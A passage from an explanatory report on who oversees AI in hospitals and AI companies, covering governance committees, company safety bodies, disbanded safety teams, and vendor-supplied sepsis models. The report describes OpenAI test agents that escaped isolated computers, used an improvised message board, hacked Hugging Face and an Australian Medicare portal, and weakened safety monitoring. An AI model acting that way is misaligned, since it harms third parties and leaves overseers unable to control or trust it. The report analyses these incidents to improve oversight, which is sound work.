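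It is less certain that the decision was medically right. Wong and colleagues didn't test the model's accuracy, and since the remaining patients were sicker, many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The researchers argue that even correct alerts can disrupt a ward with no staff to spare, but they don't report how many sepsis cases the nurses caught or missed without the alerts. Singh chaired the committee and co-wrote both papers, so most of what is known about the decision comes from someone who helped make it.

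Michigan also had two advantages that the retailer's analyst lacked. Nobody at the hospital was likely to lose a bonus when the alerts stopped, and the people who wanted them stopped were the people who used them.

The nurses could catch this fault only because it made their work harder. US bank supervisors warned about this bias in users' complaints in 2011. If the sepsis model had drifted the other way and issued too few alerts, the nurses would have had a calmer shift and probably no reason to complain. Finlayson and colleagues therefore suggest that the committee also track accuracy itself and look out for new scanners, changed diagnostic codes and new payment rules. Payment rules matter because a hospital that earns more for treating sepsis tends to record more of it. They also want anyone who reports a concern to hear back that it has been noted and, if necessary, acted on.

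### Two owners and a flag

Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, combines a governance team with named owners. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) explain in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that each of Duke's AI tools has a clinical owner and a model owner, who are accountable for its deployment. Staff report problems through the system they already use for falls and medication errors, which now has a flag for AI.

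Suppose a language model drafts a discharge summary that leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and a pharmacist spots the omission in time. The pharmacist files an ordinary safety report and ticks the flag. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team then join the hospital's usual review, alongside the tool's two owners. The reviewer records what went wrong, how serious it was and what harm it could have done, even though nobody was harmed. The owners fix the problem. If the event is severe, it goes to the leaders of AI governance, and a dashboard adds it to the counts for that tool and location. Complaints that aren't about safety, such as a tool that is awkward to use, go into a separate record.

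This keeps most of the advantages of an embedded team, because the people who know the tool help investigate and fix it, but they don't write the official account of what happened. Joyce and colleagues advise health systems to go further and separate the team that deploys a tool from the team that oversees its deployment, with no shared members if possible. They also advise handing over accountability whenever someone changes jobs, which would have helped the retailer in April.

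The flag works only if the person reporting knows that AI was involved. Patients and their families often spot medical errors before anyone else, but they rarely see the AI tools used in their care. Even a nurse may not know that a risk score on the screen comes from a model that changed last week. The published description of Duke's system covers reporting, review and repair in some detail, but not who may switch off a tool that its clinical owner wants to keep. One of the paper's authors works in Duke's AI governance program, and it has no figures on whether the design catches more faults than an ordinary reporting system would.

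### Refusing proposals and watching live tools

CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee with people from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. It has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps*. It also dropped a supplier of software that drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients, because the supplier couldn't meet its rules on patient data.

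So the committee can refuse people, which many committees can't. But this is weaker evidence about deployed models, because the 17 were proposals rather than live tools, and the supplier lost its contract over the use of data, not how its model behaved. We also can't tell whether 17 is a lot without knowing how many proposals the committee approved. The system has 260 active tools, so reviewing each one once a year would mean reviewing five a week. CommonSpirit's AI dashboard also includes a yearly count of deaths in hospital parking areas across North America, most recently 120, to show that AI is only one of many risks in healthcare. That's a fair point, but an odd one to show people whose job is to look for faults.

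Rob Allen, chief executive of Intermountain Health, which runs 33 hospitals, wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee instead of creating a new one. Below the board, teams drawn from several departments evaluate, approve and carry out AI projects in their own area, and aim to decide on an idea within 30 days.

The big advantage is that directors hear about AI as part of their normal work, from people who know the area. But when the same team approves a tool and puts it into use, the person best placed to challenge it is also responsible for delivering it. It will also be unclear which committee is responsible for some tools. Allen described one that summarizes clinical notes. A nurse had written that housekeeping was turning over a room, and the tool reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". Committees for quality, technology and nursing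 could each plausibly think another was responsible for the mistake.

Committees of both kinds tend to put more work into the decision to launch than into what follows. Bryan Health has five specialist groups that each ask 12 questions about a proposed tool, but according to Joyce and colleagues it was still working out its criteria for monitoring tools after launch. Parker and colleagues found that monitoring often took place mainly in pilots or just after launch. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review, found that 16 of 19 published frameworks stressed maintenance and monitoring.

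### Who has the time?

This happens partly because a proposal has a sponsor who wants an answer, while nobody is pressing for a review of a tool that has been running quietly for two years. Another reason is that hospitals often don't pay anyone to do the reviews.

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Ten of the 16 weren't monitoring any AI, mainly because their projects were still at an early stage of testing. The most common complaint was a lack of allocated time and resources. Some radiologists had hours for AI in their job plans, but one in Europe said, "I had to do it voluntarily without getting paid for this work".

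Hospitals sometimes try to save time by giving radiologists an on-screen button to agree or disagree with the model. One radiologist objected that only some people click, and that they tend to click on the errors. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 40 wrong. If radiologists click on half of the wrong results and one in twelve of the right ones, the hospital collects 20 reports of errors and 80 of correct results. The model then seems to be wrong 20 percent of the time, when its true error rate is 4 percent. If radiologists are tired of clicking a month later, the apparent error rate could change even though the model hasn't.

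Paid time seems to help. Chow and colleagues describe one arrangement in which local AI leads had hours set aside to review cases their colleagues had flagged and explain what had caused the model's errors. Another radiologist said that people keep reporting errors if they regularly hear what came of their reports, and otherwise go back to their routine.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the interviewer had worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of them. The researchers also chose radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it. Colleagues without that interest are unlikely to do more unpaid monitoring than they do. Parker and colleagues heard something similar at US health systems, where people warned that hospitals cannot keep relying on volunteers.

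Proper monitoring can be expensive. WellSpan Health, a system of nine hospitals, has an AI assistant that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month, and its chief operating officer told an American Hospital Association audience that a person reviews all of them. If each review takes three minutes, that is 7,000 hours a month, or full-time work for about 44 people. A hospital could review a random sample for far less, but someone would still need time to do it.

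### Guidance and a certificate

Hospitals can now turn to guidance from the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits US healthcare providers, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The two organizations published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025 (Coalition for Health AI, 2025). It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias and training.

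The two organizations recommend a formal governance structure led by someone with technical expertise, and regular updates to the hospital's board. The structure doesn't have to be a separate committee, so CommonSpirit and Intermountain could both comply. They also want each hospital to state in its policies who is responsible for monitoring, and to check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. When hospitals negotiate a contract for a tool, the organizations tell them to discuss who will monitor it.

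They recommend that hospitals voluntarily and anonymously report safety events involving AI to an independent organization. A hospital then risks less embarrassment by admitting a mistake, and other hospitals can learn from it. But a patient couldn't use such a report to find out which hospital had the faulty model.

The Joint Commission followed with a voluntary certification in June 2026. It covers how an organization manages AI and does not approve individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The Joint Commission had first considered prescribing who should sit on a governance body. William Walders, its chief digital and information officer, told Healthcare Dive that it dropped the idea after considering small hospitals, where the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler. US bank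 regulators had also become less prescriptive in April 2026, when they stopped presuming that validators would have no stake in a model.

The flexibility makes sense for a clinic in Oklahoma with one AI ultrasound machine. It also lets a large hospital earn the certificate with a committee that only gives advice. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026) announced the first award in July. The process took three weeks, although the health system had been using its own framework for four years, according to a later Healthcare Dive report. The report also cites a survey in which only 27 percent of clinicians knew how their organization handled AI governance. The certificate would be more informative if applicants had to state how many live tools they had restricted or withdrawn in the past year, and who first noticed each problem.

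### Capture or lack of time

A hospital committee can fail all five tests even if no one has tried to weaken it. The table separates the ways people who benefit from a tool could influence the committee from the ways the committee could fail through lack of time or skill.

| Test | Common answer in a hospital | How capture could work | How lack of time or skill could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseer? | Executives choose members, who keep their ordinary bosses | A member goes easy on a tool that the boss wants | A member leaves and nobody fills the seat |
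| Who funds it? | Partly the members, with their own time | Executives keep the committee small | Monitoring stops after the pilot |
| What can it see? | The tools that departments register | A department keeps a favorite tool off the list | Nobody notices that an update has added AI |
| What can it stop? | Proposals, and in some hospitals live tools | Executives call the tool a priority | The next meeting is three weeks away |
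| Whom can it tell? | Executives, and often the board | The executive who backed the tool receives the report | Nobody has time to write one |

The third test may be the hardest to pass, because a committee can't monitor a tool it doesn't know exists. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a small survey of 151 healthcare leaders, 70 percent of whom had found a tool built with AI that was handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. A doctor who builds such a tool over a weekend to save time may not mean to avoid the committee.

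Paid hours, training and a complete list of tools would help a committee that is merely overstretched, but they would do much less for one whose members know about a fault and don't want to annoy the executive who bought the model. The two failures can look the same from outside, since both produce little documentation and leave the tool in use. Executives also set the budget, so a lack of time can result from capture.

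Comparing tools might show whether a committee neglects monitoring because it lacks time or because a tool brings in money. Hospitals' use of predictive AI for billing grew from 36 to 61 percent between 2023 and 2024, Chang and colleagues found, and a billing model can raise revenue in a way that a sepsis alert usually doesn't. If a committee neglects both kinds of tool, it is probably short of time. If it checks the sepsis alerts every month but never checks the billing model, revenue may be part of the reason. The committee may also be following the Joint Commission's guidance, which recommends checking administrative tools less often. A fairer comparison would use two tools that could do patients similar harm, only one of which brings in money.

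A hospital could also pay one reviewer for a year to examine live tools and record what the committee does about each finding. If the committee starts restricting faulty tools, it had lacked the time to review them. Adding a second reviewer won't help if executives keep overriding sound findings.

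## Can a safety unit inside an AI company overrule the people who sell the model?

Hospital executives who override their AI committee are usually deciding on one purchase among many, but an AI company's model is its main product, and delaying a launch can hurt quarterly results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set up internal bodies to weigh safety against this commercial pressure. Some of these bodies can only give advice, and most of their written powers apply before launch.

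### An adviser and a board committee at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of safety leaders from several departments. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on the most severe risks, the group recommends which safeguards a model needs and whether to approve its launch or run more tests. The group's guidance then "goes to OpenAI Leadership for final decisions", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group therefore cannot block a launch itself, although leaders who ignore its written advice may have to explain why later.

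After launch, OpenAI relies on an incident response plan outlined in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to satisfy Californian and European law. Staff may learn of a problem from automated monitoring, a colleague, a user, a regulator or the press. They judge how serious it is and notify the right teams, which investigate and contain it. The framework does not name anyone who may withdraw a live model.

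The board's Safety and Security Committee has much more power on paper. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and kept it under nonprofit control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the committee in the nonprofit and gives it the right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

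The agreement also protects the committee's independence. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's, though he may attend the corporation's board meetings and receives the information its directors get. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit must warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. Delaware's terms gave the nonprofit a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, did not sit on the corporation's board (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), thought the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role".

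The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had formally requested two delays to models and had caused others by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reported the testimony and found it encouraging. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why. The delays also came before release. The committee's power to require safeguards probably covers live models, but it is not publicly known to have withdrawn one.

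Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can oversee the company properly. In September 2026 every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, and about a month remained to appoint a second independent director. Two directors who had joined both boards that summer ran significant OpenAI customers. Directors on both boards have to disregard revenue when deciding some agenda items and consider it when deciding others. The critics also found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, had its own staff. Without staff, it may have to accept the company's account of a model, and Aghion and Tirole's work suggests that real authority would then return to the company.

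OpenAI may have lent the committee staff without announcing it. Under the California agreement, the corporation must provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. Kolter could therefore ask for ten engineers, but if the corporation objected, the decision would go to a board whose members are almost all directors of the corporation.

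### An officer, a trust and several councils

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer runs its policy on severe risks from more capable models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the role in October 2024. Under the 2025 versions of the policy, he and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether safeguards were good enough for a release. Staff could report policy breaches to him. Kaplan has the rank that JPMorgan's model reviewers lacked, but he also has a founder's stake in the company and helps lead the research behind its products.

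Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. Kaplan argued in *Time* magazine that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop alone while its rivals carried on. He may be right, but he was the officer responsible for the policy, and he was publicly defending the removal of its strongest constraint.

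Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works more slowly. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of the directors, but they don't approve launches. If they objected to how the company was handling a live model, they would have to change the board and wait for the new directors to act. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

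In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. This was a cautious reading of the policy, because the company could have waited for evidence from current models. Anthropic interpreted the policy itself, though a company that misleads investors in such a filing risks legal penalties.

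Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the company's models and projects, while its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from very capable systems. Under Google's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can go on general release only after a suitable governance body accepts the case that it is safe. The framework lists both councils as examples of such bodies. It also provides for reviews of the safety case after launch, but does not specify who could withdraw the model.

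| Body | Before launch | After launch | Stop authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | Helps reassess them | None; company leaders decide |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can delay or halt a release | Oversees deployment and can require safeguards | Yes for releases, probably for live models |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides with the chief executive | Receives reports of policy breaches | Shared with the chief executive |
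| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chooses directors | Chooses directors | Only indirectly, through the board |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Judge the case for safety | Review changes to that case | Yes for some releases, unclear for live models |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest right of these bodies to overrule the people who sell the model, but it is also the furthest from the engineers. A committee of part-time directors can't notice right away that a chatbot has become sycophantic, so it depends on people inside the company to notice the problem and report it. Companies have repeatedly broken up the teams that might have done so.

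### Teams that companies broke up

| Team | What happened | The company's explanation | The critics' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's machine-learning ethics team | Twitter cut nearly all of it in November 2022 | Elon Musk said the company was losing more than $4 million a day | Twitter lost the people who had published faults in its own algorithms |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | Microsoft shrank it from about 30 people to seven in 2022, and closed it in March 2023 | Other staff worked on responsible AI, in a central office and in product teams | Former members said they had turned the central office's principles into product designs |
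| OpenAI's Superalignment team | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after both leaders resigned | The work would continue across the research groups | Jan Leike, one of the leaders, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | OpenAI split it up in October 2024, when its leader left | The company supported his decision and moved the staff to other teams | Miles Brundage, the leader, wrote that no AI laboratory was ready for AGI, including OpenAI |
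| OpenAI's Preparedness team | The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026 | OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team | No single team has the whole picture any more |

The companies' explanations could be true. Musk cut about half of Twitter's staff, and Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people, so neither company necessarily singled out its ethics team. Moving safety researchers into product or research groups also brings them closer to the models. Journalists are more likely to write about a safety team that closes than one that survives, so we can't tell from these cases how often companies close their safety teams.

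When Microsoft cut its Ethics and Society team to seven people, a vice president told staff that the chief executive and the chief technology officer badly wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers, according to a recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer. The team had done useful work, such as warning that an image generator could damage artists' livelihoods. But it had no veto, so Microsoft could close the team without first overruling a formal refusal.

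A promised budget doesn't protect a safety team much either. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. When Leike resigned, he said the team had struggled to get enough computing power, and *Fortune* later reported that it never received the promised share. The team studied how to control future systems and did not monitor ChatGPT, but a monitoring team would have the same difficulty if it had to compete with a product team for computing power.

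The dispute over the Preparedness team is partly about wording, since both sides agree that senior specialists now handle biological, cyber and other risks separately. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) said that these specialists all report to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. She could combine their findings, so the critics may be too pessimistic about whether anyone sees all the risks together. But a manager with several other responsibilities may have less time for this than a dedicated team.

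The change also came at an awkward time. The *Financial Times* dated it to the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. In its May framework, OpenAI had listed the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems among the people who could propose changes to its rules. Not For Private Gain reports that the Head of Safety Systems announced his departure days before the attack.

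### Everyone at Meta had signed

Having someone in a safety post does not ensure that they will refuse anything. In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that set out acceptable behavior for the company's chatbots. The document allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

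Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said the examples involving children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them only after Reuters asked about them.

The approvers could have acted in good faith. They may not have liked the rules, and the document described what Meta would tolerate without claiming that every permitted answer was a good one. A lawyer may have checked whether an answer was legal and a policy specialist whether Meta could defend it in public, each leaving someone else to judge whether it was right for a child. The approvers may also have missed a few terrible examples in 200 pages.

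People at Meta also knew what their chief executive wanted. Two people told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for being too cautious with digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Nobody has shown that his views influenced the approvals. Still, a reviewer who objected to flirtatious chatbots would have been opposing something the most powerful person in the company seemed to want.

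Readers can't tell from a signature whether the signer was free to refuse. Meta could make its approvals more informative by asking each reviewer to record the strongest objection they considered and what changed because of it. It could also give one reviewer, whose pay and promotion don't depend on chatbot use, the power to strike out a rule.

### OpenAI's agents and the missing owner

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several unreleased models could hack software. Working as agents, the models escaped the isolated computers they ran on and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI needed someone to watch these models and switch them off, even though they were not products, because they were acting on other people's computers.

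OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop them. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the date of the June decision, which Not For Private Gain takes from the company's technical report.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The warning did not reach the leaders who later needed it |
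| June 27 | Responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests | They advised that stopping the tests was not required |
| July 4 to 8 | Agents had crashed an internal software server | The security team rebuilt it, and the tests resumed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| July 19 to 21 | A security alert led staff to the agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and made its role public |

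The responders who let the tests continue didn't have all the information. The team that saw the message board in May and the leaders who handled the server crash in July each knew only part of what had happened. The kitchen-appliance retailer had the same difficulty tracing its refund errors. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have been responsible for combining the reports and deciding whether the tests should go on.

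OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company improved the software after learning how this attack worked, so it may do less well against a new kind.

In June, OpenAI's responders needed a reason to stop an activity, but the company has since changed that default for the most serious alerts. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

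This default makes sense even if most alerts are false. Suppose a pause wastes $50,000 of computing time and a break-in would cost $20 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 in 400. The default leaves less of that judgment to an engineer with a deadline, who might demand much stronger evidence because they would bear the whole delay but only a small part of the damage.

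The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but did not name those people in its announcement. The restart decision matters more, because the July tests resumed after a repair that proved inadequate. If the research team approves its own restarts, people who want results will again decide whether a repair is good enough.

Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a research group that spends $10 million running a model needs about another $2 million to monitor it. Whoever controls that budget will be tempted to exempt tests that seem safe. In October OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, so whoever owns the monitoring has to protect it from the models as well as from budget pressure.

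### Eighty-four days to tell Australia

The Medicare breach raised the question of who tells the people affected. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that on June 18 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and reached public and non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that it may also have compromised three other government systems. OpenAI told the government on September 10.

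About eight of the 12 weeks passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. The company found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the *Guardian* and on OpenAI's own account. Better monitoring could have shortened those eight weeks, but the other four resulted from a decision to wait.

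OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the Australian agencies a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. An agency with a security hole in its website needs to know at once, even if the first message contains only a date and the address of the affected page. Because investigators want to get the facts right before they write to a government, an organization can avoid this conflict by letting someone other than the lead investigator decide when to send the first warning.

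The warning came as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny also reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and said Altman did not mention it. It isn't clear from this whether Altman knew. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

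The Australian side was slow too. The agency that runs Medicare's systems read the email on September 11, told the country's cyber-intelligence service on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays and worries in Canberra. OpenAI could have avoided some of this by phoning a senior official instead of writing to a shared inbox.

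On September 16, OpenAI announced a procedure for publicly disclosing such incidents. Any employee can report a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The company promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complicated cases involving third parties will generally take longer. The Medicare breach would probably have been one of these, although OpenAI says it may issue an early notice before an investigation ends.

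Employees who think the company is wrongly keeping an incident private can appeal to senior leaders. This is better than leaving the decision with their own managers, but senior leaders also have a lot to lose from an embarrassing disclosure. OpenAI could let employees appeal to Kolter's committee instead, since its members must put the mission first on safety matters.

OpenAI disclosed six incidents when it announced the procedure. In October it added four more, involving financial, medical and government data, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). It rated two of the four as critical, but had taken months to discover or disclose them. A company that searches old records carefully will find more old incidents, so the growing list does not show that OpenAI's agents were getting worse. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried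 and Sabin that the disclosures were voluntary because the industry had no shared standard, although state laws require companies to report some serious incidents.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. No court has tested the claim yet. The case could reveal who knew about the message board in May and whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. If the committee didn't know about them, its power to stop a model was of little use in June.

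### Rules that protect the person who objects

European Union law gives internal overseers some protection. Under Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. This function must have enough authority and resources, and access to the management body (usually the board). Its head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to that body and can warn it about risks. The company can't remove the head without the management body's prior approval.

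Requiring the board's approval would stop a product chief from quietly dismissing a compliance head who objected to a launch. JPMorgan's chief risk officer was due to get similar protection after the London Whale losses. But the rule offers little protection if the board agrees with the product chief. When Musk took over Twitter in 2022, he became its sole director, so he alone could have given the board's approval at the parent company. But the law applies to the company that provides the service in Europe, which may have other directors.

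Article 41 of the Digital Services Act covers only compliance with that act, not every fault in an AI model. The head of compliance must ensure that the company identifies serious risks and acts on them, but has no express power to switch off a product. The rule protects only that person's job, so the company could still move the analysts who supply the evidence. Leaving the compliance function without adequate resources would break the law, but a regulator would have to notice.

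Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to dividing responsibility for severe risks among several people. A board committee might oversee the risks, while executives such as the heads of research and product own them. A chief risk officer, or someone similar, supports and monitors the work, and an internal auditor provides assurance. The person who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development. Signatories also promise to provide enough staff, money and computing power for these jobs, and not to retaliate against workers who report concerns to the authorities.

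These commitments would help with several of the failures at AI companies. A chief risk officer with a guaranteed share of computing power would not have to struggle to get it, as the Superalignment team did. But signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined in July 2025, a few weeks before Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules.

OpenAI signed the EU code. Its framework makes one of its companies responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the code. The Irish company's directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes. A regulator can see from this which company to pursue, but not which executive should have put May's warning together with July's server crash. The framework is a public summary, and the full version may contain more names.

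The vice president who now runs OpenAI's safety teams is also responsible for research. Under the code, an executive who runs research may own the risks but may not monitor them. To comply, OpenAI would need a different senior executive to monitor the risks, with enough staff to find what the researchers have missed.

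## How much can be left to the company that supplied the model?

Most organizations that use AI buy at least some of it, so the people who could explain a model's mistakes often work for another company. Chang and colleagues found that 80 percent of the US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had models from the company that supplied their records software, though about half also used models they had built themselves. A hospital committee can't order the vendor's engineers to look into a strange alert, and the kitchen-appliance retailer can't order its supplier to check refund answers.

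The vendor knows how it built the model and what it has changed since. It may also have hundreds of customers, which helps it detect rare faults. If a model goes badly wrong for one patient in 20,000, a hospital that treats 30,000 patients a year would see one or two cases a year and might put them down to bad luck. Seven hundred hospitals of that size would see about 1,050. But the vendor can spot the pattern only if the hospitals report what happened to those patients. The hospital knows who turned out to be ill, just as the retailer knows which customers returned blenders.

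### Two versions of a sepsis model

Epic Systems released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, including Michigan's, which paused the alerts in 2020. An early outside test on admitted patients found that the model flagged 33 percent of the patients who had sepsis (its sensitivity) and that 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value).

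*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the same version on 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments, using Epic's recommended alert threshold, a score of 6. Within six hours of an alert, the period Epic also recommended, sensitivity was 14.7 percent and about one alert in 13 was right. Counting sepsis at any point in the hospital stay raised sensitivity to 41 percent, but half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

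The Houston patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and relatively poor, and Ostermayer and colleagues think they probably differed from the patients Epic had used to develop the model. Epic had also defined sepsis differently. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order arrives late.

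Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

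| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that threshold | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 1.8% |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model beat the old one on every measure at every site. Epic's own tests had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, so its claims held up reasonably well. But scores varied more widely across the sites, and a hospital couldn't have used Epic's figures to predict where in that range it would fall. Michigan and Oregon, which had the lowest scores, contributed only large specialist hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker and sepsis is harder to predict.

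These figures leave out some patients who already had sepsis in their first hour. Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and at Michigan this excluded 30 percent of sepsis cases. Catching 60 percent of the rest means catching about 42 percent of all cases. An early warning might not have helped the excluded patients much, because they were ill almost as soon as they arrived, but a committee that saw only the 60 percent figure would overestimate the share of sepsis cases the model catches.

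### One threshold at two hospitals

If Epic had set everybody's alert threshold at 37, which suits Emory, Michigan would have had fewer alerts but would have caught less than 60 percent of its cases, possibly much less. If Epic had set it at 14, which suits Michigan, Emory would have caught more cases, but its nurses would have dealt with more false alarms. All four health systems had already tuned the model to their own patients, so the study can't show how far apart the thresholds would be without tuning.

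Even when each hospital sets its own threshold, the model creates more work at some hospitals than at others. For every 10,000 patients, Michigan would flag about 1,900 to find 246 with sepsis, while Emory would flag about 840 to find 210. Epic can't decide from Wisconsin whether Michigan's extra alarms are worth it. Someone at Michigan has to make that decision, because it depends on how many nurses are free to answer the alarms.

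Epic told the researchers that 95 organizations, with a total of 731 hospitals, were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 organizations were still using the first, three years after its replacement came out. Wong and colleagues don't explain why. Tuning takes data and staff time, and a busy committee may not want to replace a tool that nobody is complaining about. Epic could have withdrawn the old version, but hospitals that weren't ready would have lost their alerts. Epic repaired the model, but a hospital's patients benefited only if someone there was responsible for installing the new version.

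### What bank supervisors expected of vendors

US bank supervisors used to spell out what a model's vendor and the bank using it should each do. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to require evidence from the vendor of how it had built the model, along with test results and a clear account of where the model might fail. They also told banks to expect the vendor to keep monitoring the model after the sale, disclose the results to clients and update the model as appropriate. The bank still had to check how the model performed in its own use against actual outcomes, keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and plan for losing the vendor.

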